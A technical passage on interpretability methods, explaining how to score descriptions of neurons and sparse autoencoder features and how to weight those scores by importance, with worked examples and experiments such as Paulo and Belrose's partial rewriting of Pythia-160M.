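3. Have the model continue each of the 30 scoring passages for up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature amplified.
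4. Give both continuations to the judge, each followed by "The above passage contains an amplified amount of", and record the probability of the description as the next words.

Paulo and colleagues used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B as the judge because its probabilities are better calibrated than a chat model's.

The tests used features from a late layer of Gemma 2 9B. The features of a trained autoencoder scored higher than those of a randomly initialised one, and real descriptions scored higher than descriptions shuffled between features. Across features, the intervention score had a slight negative correlation with the fuzzing score, which measures how well a description matches activations. This suggests that some features with no simple pattern in their inputs have an effect that is easy to describe. It doesn't mean that good input descriptions are bad output descriptions, because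 the two scores applied to different descriptions of the same features. Intervention scores were low in early layers, whose effects reach the output only after much more processing.

#### Why the interventions need equal strength

Amplifying almost any feature enough makes the model produce the same few words after every prompt, and a judge can easily recognise a description of those words. A stronger intervention can therefore raise the score even if the feature is no easier to understand. Paulo and colleagues compare scores only at the same intervention strength, which they define as the average KL divergence between the model's normal and altered next-token distributions. They use binary search to adjust each feature's amplification until the divergence is within 10% of a chosen value.

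Intervening on every feature with equal strength makes the comparison between descriptions fair, but it also removes the feature's importance from the score. A feature with almost no effect in normal use gets as strong an intervention as one the model depends on. The score must therefore be weighted by importance, measured separately, such as by ablation on ordinary text.

A description based on amplifying a feature may cover an effect that the feature never has in normal use. Suppose ablating a feature on the test prompts produces a KL divergence of 0.0001 nats, and the intervention amplifies the feature until the divergence is 0.1 nats. Since the divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift in the logits, the intervention shifts them about 30 times as far as the ablation does.

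*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, by Guo, Li and Chen, suggests how far amplification can go before it stops reflecting normal behaviour. They used gradients to predict the effect of steering. When they steered each feature by its highest observed activation, the predictions had the right sign for nearly all features. At five times that amount, the real effect of most features differed from the prediction by more than half.

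### Scoring the input, the output and the link between them

Liu and colleagues give each feature three descriptions and score them separately. Their system, DAFI, is a language model agent that writes the descriptions, tests them, and revises any that fail, for up to ten rounds.

- **Input score.** A language model writes prompts that should activate the feature and closely related prompts that shouldn't. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of the former that activate it and the share of the latter that don't. Both shares must reach 0.8 to pass.
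- **Output score.** This is the share of the total increase in logits that falls on tokens matching the description, minus a penalty for matching tokens whose logits fell. The pass mark is 0.5.
- **Functional score.** A language model judge rates from 1 to 5 how well the evidence supports a stated link between the input and the output. The pass mark is 4.

For example, suppose amplifying a feature for cats raises the logit of "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and an unrelated word by 1, and lowers "fierce" by 1. The description "affectionate words" gets an output score of 5/6, or 0.83. The broader description "adjectives for animals" also matches "fierce", so it gets 5/6 − 1/6, or 0.67. Like a substitution score, the output score is a fraction of the feature's own effect, so it doesn't depend on how large that effect is.

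DAFI averaged 91.4% on the input score across 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, compared with 78.3% for SAGE, an earlier agent. It averaged 66.7% on the output score, compared with 27.8% for TokenChange. But DAFI receives its scores and can revise its descriptions to raise them, while TokenChange writes only one description. When Liu and colleagues gave a general coding agent the same pass marks as targets and no limit on computation, it reached 54.8% on 25 features. Much of DAFI's advantage over TokenChange may therefore come from revising its descriptions in response to its scores.

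DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote and judged the descriptions. GPT-5.6 Sol re-judged them from the same evidence and agreed with 87.1% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pass decisions on the output score and 80.4% on the functional score. Two researchers rated 40 features without seeing the scores, and their ratings had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with the functional score.

Of 250 features, 215 passed on both the input and the output. Liu and colleagues sorted these by how the two descriptions were related:

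| Relation | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same concept | 29.3% | Active on construction materials, promotes "mortar" and "limestone" |
| Different concepts with a clear link | 63.7% | Active on tourism, promotes "Malibu" and "Kauai" |
| No established link | 7.0% | Active on "progress", promotes "whilst" and "enquiry" |

So the input and output descriptions differed for 70.7% of the features. It is less certain how much this matters, because the line between the top two rows is a matter of judgement. Liu and colleagues' middle row includes a feature that is active on legal citations and promotes "amended" and "statutes", although many people would call that one concept. A reader of the input description could probably guess the general area of the output for most features, but would often miss the specific effect.

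### Input attribution and output contribution

An amplification test needs a new run of the model for each component. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, use gradients to measure both ends of a component instead. Their system extends the neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 8B that the same group traced with RelP. For a neuron with activation n, it calculates:

input attribution of token i = xᵢ · ∂n/∂xᵢ

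output contribution to logit j = n · ∂ℓⱼ/∂n

where xᵢ is the vector that represents token i at the start of the network, and ℓⱼ is the logit of a possible next token j. Input attribution shows which earlier tokens made the neuron active. A list of top-activating texts shows only where it was active, which is often somewhere else. Outside the first three layers, the eight preceding tokens were not enough to account well for a neuron's activation.

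ADAG groups neurons with similar attributions and contributions into clusters, and a language model writes separate input and output descriptions for each cluster. A simulator then predicts the attributions from the input description and the contributions from the output description. Each description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values, and ADAG keeps the highest-scoring input description and output description for each cluster.

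Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with an expert's for eight hand-picked clusters that help the model name the capital of the state containing Dallas:

| Description | Expert | Language model, best of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Input attribution | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| Output contribution | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The language model's advantage on outputs is probably smaller than it looks. It had 20 attempts per cluster, and the score in the table is the same one used to pick the best attempt. The simulator was also a language model, and it may interpret another model's wording better than a person's.

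Ablating whole clusters tests their descriptions without a simulator. The model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. When Arora and colleagues set the cluster "capital city first token" to zero, the top answer became "Texas", at 93.4%. Ablating the cluster "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Both results fit the descriptions, but ablating most other clusters had little effect on the top answers, so the test provides little evidence about those clusters' descriptions.

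In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues studied a prompt that led the model to give harmful medical advice in 28% of its responses. Setting a cluster labeled "urgent medication reminders" to zero reduced the rate to 0%, but they concluded that the cluster seemed to handle following instructions in general. A weight based on this effect would be large even though the label would poorly describe what caused it.

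### Correlation with a behaviour is not an effect on it

Researchers often look for the features behind a behaviour by finding the ones whose activations correlate with it. Guo, Li and Chen show why such a discovery score doesn't work as an importance weight, though it would be convenient because it needs no interventions.

Suppose two features always have the same activation, and later layers use only one of them. Both features correlate perfectly with the output, but changing the unused one doesn't affect the output. More text of the same kind can't reveal which feature is used, because the two activations will always be equal. The gradient distinguishes them because it measures how the output responds to each feature separately.

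Guo, Li and Chen tested features from four pairs of language models and sparse autoencoders on eleven tasks, such as recalling capitals and simple arithmetic. For each feature, they fitted a linear regression to predict the log probability of the correct answer from the feature's activation at the last token. If the slope were causal, it would equal the effect of amplifying the feature. In the median case, the effect estimated from gradients was only 2.8–4.6% of the slope, depending on the model. They also made small interventions on features chosen for their large slopes, and the measured effects matched the gradient estimates almost exactly.

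They also ablated single features. When an ablation had some effect, gradients predicted its sign correctly in 91–97% of cases, and the regression did so in 17–35%. The comparison counted a prediction of zero as wrong, and the regression often predicted zero because it covered only the last token. In three of the models, about a third of the selected features had a noticeable estimated effect where the regression predicted almost none.

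In one example, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with a probability of 34.9%. Ablating the feature with the highest discovery score hardly changed this probability, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%. Guo, Li and Chen chose this example afterwards as an illustration, but the mismatch between discovery rank and ablation effect was general. On new prompts, sets of up to ten features chosen by gradient had larger ablation effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or regression slopes, for every model and task. The gradient sets also had larger effects than sets chosen by the more elaborate discovery method that the researchers used for their main tests, in three of the four models.

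Discovery scores can still suggest candidates. But if used as importance weights, they would credit some components with effects they don't have and miss the real effects of others.

### Which weights go with which descriptions

An explanation that predicts the result of an ablation is the most direct match for an ablation weight. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, treat such predictions as a separate kind of explanation from feature descriptions. They trained models to predict whether replacing certain activations would change another model's answer, and to what. Running the replacement shows whether a prediction is right, so no judge is needed. But each replacement covered a block of layers at one token, so these explanations don't yet apply to single neurons or features.

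For ordinary descriptions, the fair pairings depend on how the researcher measured the weight:

| Importance weight | Input description | Output description |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect of ablation on ordinary text | Fair, if the claim is only that people can predict when influential components are active | Fair, if the test uses the same ablation, or amplification within the normal range, where the component is normally active |
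| Direct effect on the logits | Fair for the same limited claim | Fair, including descriptions from VocabProj, which cover the same path |
| Effect on one task's logits | Fair, if the test uses that task's prompts | Fair, if the description covers the same logits, as in ADAG |
| Effect of amplifying by a fixed amount | Not fair, because the weight doesn't depend on when the component is normally active | Fair, if the test amplifies by the same amount |
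| Correlation with a behaviour | Not fair, because it isn't a causal effect | Not fair, for the same reason |

The condition about where the component is normally active is easy to overlook. Gur-Arieh and colleagues amplify features after neutral openings such as "I think", where many features would normally be inactive. The feature that promotes "war" might have a different effect after these openings than in business news. Zero ablation of a sparse feature changes the output only through tokens where the feature is active, so an output description tested on neutral openings may not explain the effect used to calculate the weight. Paulo and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from passages that activate the feature.

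Input and output descriptions can give very different weighted means for the same network. Suppose the three neurons' scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 are for input descriptions, and their output descriptions score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8 on the same scale. With the same ablation weights, the weighted mean is 0.26 for inputs and 0.75 for outputs. Neuron C accounts for most of the difference, because its effect is easy to describe but the inputs that activate it are not. If the claim is that people understand both when these neurons are active and what they do, each neuron should get the lower of its two scores, which gives a weighted mean of 0.21.

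## Combining scores and importance weights into one number

The substitution score and the mean-ablation effect combine exactly. Let Dₖ be the damage from fixing component k at its mean, and Nₖ the damage from replacing its activations with the predictions from its description. The score is then 1 − Nₖ/Dₖ. If Dₖ is also the importance weight, it cancels:

S = Σ Dₖ(1 − Nₖ/Dₖ) / Σ Dₖ = 1 − Σ Nₖ / Σ Dₖ

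The weighted mean is therefore the share of the total damage that the descriptions prevent, where the total comes from ablating the components one at a time. For the three-neuron example:

| Neuron | Mean-ablation effect, D (nats) | Damage with predictions, N (nats) | Score, 1 − N/D | Damage prevented, D − N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.002 | 0.0004 | 0.8 | 0.0016 |
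| C | 0.030 | 0.0240 | 0.2 | 0.0060 |
| Sum | 0.033 | 0.0245 | | 0.0085 |

The result is 1 − 0.0245/0.033, or 0.26. The identity holds only if N and D are computed on the same inputs and token positions, with the same output measure.

### Adding up before dividing

The right-hand side of the identity never divides by a single component's effect, so it avoids the problem of denominators close to zero. For example, a fourth neuron might have no real effect, but noise could give it a D of 0.000001 and an N of 0.000003. Its score would be −2, which would pull the plain mean from 0.63 to just below zero. The weighted mean would stay at 0.26 because the neuron adds almost nothing to either sum. A researcher who adds up the damage before dividing can include weak components without scoring them individually.

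Noise can still distort the score if the effects are absolute changes in loss, because it then accumulates in both sums. If the real totals are 3 nats for D and 1.5 for N, the score should be 0.5, but 3.7 nats of accumulated noise in each sum lowers it to 1 − 5.2/6.7, or 0.22.

Negative scores have to stay negative. If C's predictions did 0.045 nats of damage instead of 0.024, C would score −0.5 and the total would be −0.38. Setting C's score to zero would raise the total to 0.08, but that figure is valid only for a different procedure, in which C is fixed at its mean activation because its description's predictions do more damage than the mean. The researcher then has to choose which descriptions to discard using one set of texts and calculate the total on another.

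To get a confidence interval, the researcher can resample the texts with replacement many times and recalculate both sums, N and D, from each resample. Resampling N and D separately would usually overstate the uncertainty, because a text on which a component matters a lot tends to raise both.

### Scores that aren't fractions of an effect

A weighted mean of correlations or detection scores has no such interpretation. Guessing scores 0.5 on detection, so three useless descriptions have a weighted mean of 0.5 whatever the weights, even though they prevent no damage. Rescaling the score so that guessing gets 0 would bring that mean to 0, but the score still wouldn't measure how much damage a description prevents, because detection counts every test text equally, including texts on which the component hardly affects the output.

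For the best method in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, reading the average correlation as a share of what the neurons do would be wrong by a factor of five, even though correlation looks like a fraction because it runs from 0 to 1.

A weighted mean of correlations is the expected correlation for a component picked at random with probability proportional to its effect. It is a reasonable summary of how good the descriptions of the important components are, but it is not the share of behaviour explained.

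Two other scores fit the identity, at least in part. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's recovery already has the form 1 − N/D, so if the effects are positive, weighting it by D gives the share of the summed effects that the programs recover. Multiplying effect-weighted recall by D and summing gives the share of the total effect that falls on inputs that fit the descriptions, but this share should still be reported with a measure of precision.

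### When a few components have most of the weight

The weighted mean of a hundred thousand scores can depend on a handful of them. The effective number of components measures this:

n_eff = (Σ Dₖ)² / Σ Dₖ²

It equals n if all n components have the same effect, and 1 if only one component has any effect. For the three neurons, it is 0.033² / 0.000905, or 1.2.

The formula for n_eff comes from the standard error of the weighted mean. If the scores have independent errors with standard deviation σ, the variance of the weighted mean is σ² Σ Dₖ² / (Σ Dₖ)², so its standard error is σ/√n_eff. With σ = 0.1, the weighted mean of the three scores has a standard error of 0.091, compared with 0.058 for the plain mean. Neither average reduces an error common to all the scores, such as one caused by a lenient judge.

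The faster the effects fall from the largest to the smallest, the lower n_eff gets. The table illustrates this for the 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, using three simple rules for how the effects fall rather than measured effects.

| Effect of the kth largest neuron, proportional to | Weight of the largest neuron | Weight of the top 100 | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√k | 0.07% | 1.4% | 134,500 |
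| 1/k | 7.3% | 38% | 113 |
| 1/k^1.5 | 38% | 92% | 5.7 |

The choice of output measure can change how concentrated the importance weights are. If the logit shifts fall as 1/k, the KL weights fall as 1/k², and the effective number of components drops from 113 under the logit measure to 2.5 under KL.

Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, widens the differences further. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025), which studies how altering a handful of neurons can cripple a language model, uses perplexity partly because the exponential makes it sensitive to local damage. That sensitivity is a drawback for importance weights. A neuron that adds 5 nats of loss increases the loss 167 times as much as one that adds 0.03 nats, but it raises perplexity about 4,800 times as much.

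It is better to keep the weights unchanged and publish n_eff beside the total, along with the scores of the few components that dominate it and the total without them. In the three-neuron example, the weighted mean is 0.26 with neuron C and 0.83 without it, and n_eff is 1.2, so a reader can see that the result depends mostly on one neuron. Taking the square roots of the weights would reduce neuron C's influence, but the resulting mean of 0.40 wouldn't be a share of anything.

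### Sampling components by their estimated effect

Scoring a sample of the descriptions is enough to estimate the total, but a uniform sample of components works badly when the weights are uneven. Under the 1/k rule, the top 100 neurons have 38% of the weight, and a uniform sample of 400 neurons has a 92% chance of containing none of them.

The alternative is to draw components with probability proportional to their estimated effects, for example from attribution patching. Let qₖ be the probability of drawing component k on each draw. For every component drawn, the researcher measures the exact effect Dₖ and the score sₖ, and calculates

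S ≈ Σ (Dₖ/qₖ) sₖ / Σ (Dₖ/qₖ)

where both sums run over the draws, so a component drawn three times counts three times. Dividing by qₖ corrects for the fact that some components were more likely to enter the sample than others. If the estimates are perfect, Dₖ/qₖ is the same for every component, and the formula reduces to a plain mean of the sampled scores. The sampling has already done the weighting.

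An easy mistake is to sample components by effect and then multiply each score by Dₖ without dividing by qₖ, which weights the scores by Dₖ². For the three neurons, this gives 0.20 instead of 0.26. The error would be much larger if the top few components differed more from the rest.

Bad estimates of the effects don't bias the result in a large sample, but they make it noisier. Suppose a network has equal numbers of neurons like A, B and C, and attribution patching estimates the C-type effects at 0.0009 nats instead of 0.030 because of saturation. Only 23% of the draws are then C-type neurons, and each of these counts 33 times as much as any other draw. The formula still tends to 0.26, but 100 draws now provide only about as much information as 28 equally weighted ones. The researcher can see this by putting the values of Dₖ/qₖ into the formula for n_eff.

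An estimate of exactly zero is worse, because the component can never enter the sample and its real effect is missing from the total. Mixing in some uniform sampling prevents this:

qₖ = 0.8 × (estimated effect of k / sum of estimated effects) + 0.2 / n

Every component then has some chance of being sampled. But a neuron with a large real effect and a tiny estimated effect will still be sampled rarely, and it will dominate the result when it is, so the exact checks on a random group of neurons are still necessary.

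A researcher who has measured the top group exactly can include all of it and sample only from the rest. Suppose the top 1,000 neurons have a total effect of 3 nats and a weighted mean score of 0.4, while the remaining neurons have an estimated total effect of 4.6 nats and a weighted mean score of 0.1. The overall score is (3 × 0.4 + 4.6 × 0.1) / 7.6, or about 0.22. Reporting the top group's 0.4 for the whole network would nearly double the overall score.

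### Counting what nobody has described

So far, the total covers only components that have a description. Leaving out the remainder, which is everything else the network does, rewards researchers for describing less. For example, dropping neuron C for lack of a good description would more than triple the weighted mean. Giving each undescribed component a score of 0 at its full weight, which means setting N equal to D, fixes this.

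With sparse autoencoders, part of the remainder has no component to attach to. The autoencoder never rebuilds the activation perfectly, so each activation x is the sum of a reconstruction and an error term:

x = decode(a) + e

where a lists the feature activations, decode turns them back into an activation vector, and e is whatever is missing. When *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* inserts autoencoders at all 26 layers of a model, it keeps e in the sum. The network's output then stays exactly the same until someone ablates a feature. This is the right way to measure single features, but it also lets the network use information that no feature carries and no description covers.

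Setting e to zero measures the importance of that information. It is the same as replacing the activation with its reconstruction, so the rise in loss from the replacement is the error term's own ablation effect. If R is this effect, the total becomes

S = Σ (Dₖ − Nₖ) / (Σ Dₖ + R)

If A, B and C were features and R were 0.010 nats, the score would fall from 0.26 to 0.0085/0.043, or 0.20. Even with perfect descriptions of all three, the score would be only 0.77.

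*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports R for nine models, measured on 256 validation texts each. The table below shows six of them. Its last column converts the loss into the fall in the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token.

| Model | Loss of the original model (nats) | Loss added by the reconstruction | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.958 | 0.081 | 8% |
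| Pythia-160M | 3.953 | 0.159 | 15% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.967 | 0.238 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.725 | 0.089 | 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.510 | 0.115 | 11% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.884 | 0.080 | 8% |

All of these are larger than the three example neurons' combined 0.033 nats. The figures also depend on the autoencoder's design. A variant that handles the activations' largest principal component separately and restores it afterwards lowered the added loss by 44% for Qwen 2.5 7B, but by only 0.6% for Pythia-70M.

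Some transcoders have another undescribed part, a skip connection, which is a matrix that maps the layer's input directly to its output alongside the sparse features. It improves the fit, but no feature description applies to it, so whatever passes through it belongs to the remainder. The loss added by the transcoder as a whole doesn't measure the skip connection's importance, because the skip connection lowers that loss. Measuring its importance requires ablating it separately.

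Papers often report description quality and dictionary quality separately. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), for example, scores descriptions with one pipeline and measures variance explained and added loss with another. A dictionary can score well on descriptions but badly on the other measures if it learns simple features that leave out much of what the layer does. Including R makes both results count towards the same total.

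#### The baseline for a whole layer

Adding R to a sum of single effects is only an approximation, because the effects of single components generally don't add up to their joint effect. For a whole layer, a cleaner calculation uses the loss in a few complete runs. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses three: the original model, the model with the reconstruction in place, and a baseline with the mean activation in place. The share of the layer's effect that the dictionary preserves is

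1 − (L_reconstruction − L_original) / (L_mean − L_original)

This is the ceiling for any set of descriptions of that dictionary's features.

The paper uses the mean because setting a whole layer's running sum to zero exaggerates the damage, and a baseline that adds more loss makes any dictionary look better. If the reconstruction adds 0.159 nats, the share preserved is 0.95 when the baseline adds 3 nats and 0.97 when it adds 6. Both shares seem close to perfect, although the network's typical probability for the correct token has fallen by 15%. The share should therefore always appear next to the loss in nats.

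### Checking the total by replacing everything at once

The weighted mean combines the results of many separate experiments, each with the rest of the network intact. A claim to understand a layer implies something stronger, namely that the layer's work would still get done if the predictions replaced all of its features together. Joint replacement tests this with one more kind of run:

S_joint = 1 − (L_descriptions − L_original) / (L_mean − L_original)

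Suppose mean ablation of a layer adds 0.5 nats to the loss, while substituting the dictionary's reconstruction adds 0.1 nats with real activations and 0.4 with predicted ones. The joint score is 1 − 0.4/0.5 = 0.2, which is 0.8 below a perfect score. The dictionary accounts for 0.2 of that gap and the descriptions for 0.6, so better descriptions could raise the score to at most 0.8.

The joint score can be far below the weighted mean even if the components don't overlap. Suppose that substituting the predictions for any one of 100 features causes a KL divergence of 0.00001 nats. If the errors are unrelated, the squared shifts in the logits add up, and replacing all 100 features causes a divergence of about 0.001 nats. If the errors all push the output in the same direction, the shifts themselves add up, and the divergence is about 100² × 0.00001, or 0.1 nats. A simulator that overpredicts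 activation for every feature could easily produce errors that add up this way, and testing components one at a time would not reveal it.

### The Paulo and Belrose experiment

In January 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose of the research group EleutherAI ran this test with ordinary text descriptions, in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*. They worked on the sixth layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. They had trained a transcoder with a skip connection for that layer's MLP block, using 8 billion tokens. It had 32,768 features, of which exactly 32 were active at any token.

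The rewriting went as follows:

1. An automated pipeline wrote a one-sentence description of every feature.
2. For each prompt, Llama 3 8B received a description and the text, and rated from 0 to 9 how strongly the last token fitted. Paulo and Belrose took the average rating under the model's own probabilities, which gives finer distinctions than a single answer.
3. Quantile normalisation converted each rating into an activation.
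4. The 32 largest predicted activations stayed, and all the others became zero.
5. The transcoder computed the layer's output from these predictions, and the rest of the model continued as usual.

With 10,000 prompts, this took about 327 million ratings, for a single layer of a small model and one token per prompt.

Quantile normalisation replaces each rating with the real activation value of the same rank. A rating higher than 99.95% of the ratings for a feature becomes the value higher than 99.95% of that feature's real activations. If a feature is active on one token in 1,000, only the top 0.1% of its ratings map to nonzero values. Without this step, the ratings were much too high, because Llama gave some weight to almost every description on almost every token.

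Paulo and Belrose compare the resulting loss with that of earlier versions of Pythia. The comparison is rough, because the loss on their prompts didn't fall steadily during training.

| Sixth-layer MLP replaced by | Equivalent to training on |
|---|---|
| Transcoder with real activations | 25% of the data |
| Transcoder with all activations predicted | 10–15% |
| Zero | About the same as with predicted activations |
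| Transcoder with predictions, no normalisation | Almost none |

So a simulator that ignored the descriptions and answered "inactive" every time would have done nearly as well. The first row also shows how much of the loss occurred before any description was used. An autoencoder on the residual stream of the same layer, tested on 1,000 prompts, gave similar results.

#### Random against top-scoring features

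They also tried replacing only some of the features and leaving the others at their real activations. In one version they chose the features at random, and in the other they chose those with the highest detection scores, each based on 100 active and 100 inactive texts. Replacing top-scoring features did slightly less damage than zeroing, whatever the fraction replaced, but replacing random features did more.

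This supports using detection scores to rank descriptions, since the better-scoring ones were less harmful. It also shows why the value of a detection score can't be read as the share of the layer explained. The random features had a larger ΣN than ΣD in the identity, so their joint score was negative, while sensible descriptions rarely get a detection score below 0.5.

A low loss for a chosen group of features is weak evidence unless zeroing the same group does real damage, because features with simple descriptions might also matter less. Ranking features by Dₖ − Nₖ instead would select those with the most useful descriptions.

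Paulo and Belrose plot the median absolute change in loss because a few prompts had extreme values. The median describes a typical prompt well, but it hides rare, very large changes. Medians for separate components also can't be added up, so a total based on the identity has to use means.

#### Why 99% isn't enough

Paulo and Belrose blame the descriptions' lack of specificity. Specificity is the share of inactive features that the simulator correctly marks as inactive. At any token, 32 of the 32,768 features are active and the other 32,736 are inactive. With a specificity of 99%, the simulator wrongly marks 1% of the inactive features as active, which is about 330 features, or about ten times the number that are active.

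| Specificity | False activations per token | Share of predicted activations that are real, if all 32 are found |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6,547 | 0.5% |
| 99% | 327 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 33 | 49% |
| 99.99% | 3 | 91% |

The average specificity in the experiment was around 80%. Keeping only the 32 largest predictions doesn't solve the problem of false activations, because if real and false activations looked equally strong, only about three of the 32 would be real even at 99% specificity. Quantile normalisation removes many of the false activations, but it also sets many correct ones to zero.

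A detection test with 100 inactive texts is too small to measure specificity at this level, because a description with 99% specificity gets a perfect result 37% of the time. Mistakes that are negligible for one feature add up across the many features in a dictionary.

#### How far the method of conversion is to blame

The result may understate the quality of the descriptions. Quantile normalisation gives the predictions the same spread as the real activations, however unreliable they are, so predictions with a correlation below 0.5 are less accurate than always predicting the feature's mean, which is practically zero for a feature active on one token in 1,000. OpenAI's conversion pulls unreliable predictions towards the mean and might have kept the rewritten layer above the zero baseline, but the outcome is hard to predict because the 32 largest predictions are picked afterwards.

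The conversion also had too little data. On average, a feature is active on one token in 1,024, so 10,000 prompts contain only about ten active tokens for a typical feature. The top ranks, the only ones that matter, therefore depend on about ten ratings. With 1,000 prompts, they depend on about one rating, and the loss was much worse.

When Paulo and Belrose matched the ratings to the features' real activations on the test prompts, the rewritten model did better than zeroing. They expect that 100,000 prompts would have had a similar effect, but didn't have enough compute to try it. This variant doesn't test the descriptions fairly, because the conversion contains the number and size of each feature's activations on those same prompts. It does show that part of the failure came from the conversion.

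By contrast, two features of the design limited the damage. The skip connection kept computing its real output, and only the last token of each prompt had predicted activations. Predicting activations at every token would probably do more damage, because later tokens use what the layer computed at earlier ones.

### Later attempts

No one seems to have successfully repeated the experiment with text descriptions of features. Other kinds of descriptions have produced better results, but those results aren't directly comparable.

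*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) replaced attention heads with Python programs. Each program takes the text and returns the head's attention pattern, meaning how much each token attends to each earlier one. A language model wrote the programs from examples, for about $150 in total across the 1,664 heads of four models. Each head then got the best-fitting program in its model's library, which was almost never the program written for that head.

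Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs raised perplexity on simple children's stories by as little as 16%, a loss increase of 0.15 nats. Replacing only 5–10% of the heads with programs from the wrong category raised it by more than 1,000%, so the content of the programs mattered.

Replacing a quarter of the heads doesn't mean replacing a quarter of their combined effect, though, because Hayes and colleagues started with the heads whose programs fit best, and many of these attend mainly to the first token and contribute little. In TinyLlama, deleting such heads did no more damage than replacing them until about a quarter were gone. In GPT-2 and a 3-billion-parameter Llama, replacement did less damage than deletion at every level tested. Subtracting the damage under replacement from the damage under deletion, as in D − N, would credit the programs only for the performance they preserve.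 The programs also supply only the attention pattern, while the network still computes the content that each head copies.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, reached much higher numbers by describing whole activations instead of components. One language model turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and a second turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards both for a close match. They report the fraction of variance explained,

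1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h is the real activation, ĥ the rebuilt one and h̄ the mean. This has the same form as 1 − ΣN/ΣD, with the mean as the baseline, and it reached 0.6–0.8 for three Claude models.

But the unit is squared distance between activations, so a large part of an activation that later layers don't use counts for more than a small part that determines the next word. Each text also describes one activation at one token and can run to nearly 500 tokens, whereas Paulo and Belrose's one-sentence descriptions had to cover a feature in every context where it appears.

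A good reconstruction doesn't require a true description either. The second model can learn to use any text that helps, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions contained false claims about the input, as well as sentences copied from it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out more generally that the measure compares vectors rather than claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that as reconstruction kept improving during training, the descriptions got worse at revealing the method the model had used on a maths problem and the period in which a book was written.

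Putting the rebuilt activation back into the model and measuring the added loss would at least convert the variance figure into a share of the effect on the output. A useful control would be to rebuild the activation from a copy of the last few words of the input instead of a description, and score the description only on its improvement over that.

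## Finding and removing circularity

An importance weight is circular if it depends on the descriptions, units or data that the weighted score is used to evaluate. For example, a weight is circular if it is measured by ablating each neuron only at the tokens where its description predicts activity. In the three-neuron example, this raised the weighted mean from 0.26 to 0.39 without improving any description.

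An auditor can detect this kind of circularity by making only one description worse. If the score rises, it is circular. Suppose the auditor replaces neuron C's description with a useless one. If the weights don't depend on the descriptions, the weighted mean falls from 0.26 to 0.08. If the researcher ablates C only where its description predicts activity, the useless description also reduces C's weight to zero, and the weighted mean rises from 0.39 to 0.84.

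Other forms of circularity are harder to notice because no step of the procedure uses the descriptions directly. Dependence on the descriptions can still come from the texts, the components, the choice of task, or a trained function that supplies the weights.

### Shared data

Suppose a component has a true weight w, and its description has a true score s. The researcher measures w + ε and s + η, where the errors ε and η both average zero over repeated samples of text. The expected product of the two measurements is

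E[(w + ε)(s + η)] = ws + w·E[η] + s·E[ε] + E[εη] = ws + Cov(ε, η)

The middle terms vanish because the errors average to zero. The covariance also vanishes if the weight and the score come from independent samples of text. If they come from the same texts, an unusual sample can shift both, so the covariance may not be zero.

For example, suppose a neuron matters in two equally common kinds of text. In news, ablating it adds 0.06 nats, and its description fits. In fiction, ablating it adds 0.02 nats, and the description doesn't fit. The true weight is 0.04 and the true score is 0.5, so the product should be 0.020. A sample with more news than usual raises both measurements, and with n shared texts the covariance is 0.01/n:

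| Texts in the sample | Expected product, same texts | Expected product, separate texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0300 | 0.0200 |
| 10 | 0.0210 | 0.0200 |
| 100 | 0.0201 | 0.0200 |

With 100 texts, the error is 0.5%. For a sparse feature, though, n is the number of texts on which it is active, and even a large sample may contain only a few. If descriptions generally fit best where components matter most, the errors all have the same sign, so they don't cancel when many components are added up.

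The link between effect and fit in this example is real, and a researcher may want to count it. Effect-weighted recall counts all of it, giving 0.75 for large, representative samples. Multiplying two averages from the same n texts counts only 1/n of it, so the result depends on the number of texts.

To check for this error, a researcher can split the texts in half and calculate the weighted mean twice, first with weights and scores from the same half, then with weights from one half and scores from the other. Swapping the halves, repeating the second calculation and averaging its two results uses every text for both weights and scores.

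#### Substitution scores

Separate samples are the wrong remedy for a substitution score. The score divides by the component's own effect, so it is wrong on average even if the measured effect is right on average. Suppose the true mean-ablation effect, D, is 0.002 nats, but half of all samples give 0.0015 and the other half give 0.0025. For simplicity, suppose the damage with predictions, N, is always 0.001.

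| | Measured D = 0.0015 | Measured D = 0.0025 | Average | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, 1 − N/D | 0.333 | 0.600 | 0.467 | 0.500 |
| Damage prevented, D − N | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |

Multiplying this score by a weight from separate texts gives an average of 0.00093, which is 7% too low. The difference D − N is right on average because it never divides by a noisy effect. Measuring D and N on the same texts also helps, because their shared errors cancel. The weighted mean still divides by the sum of all the effects, but the relative error of that sum is usually much smaller than that of a single weak effect.

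#### Choosing descriptions and components

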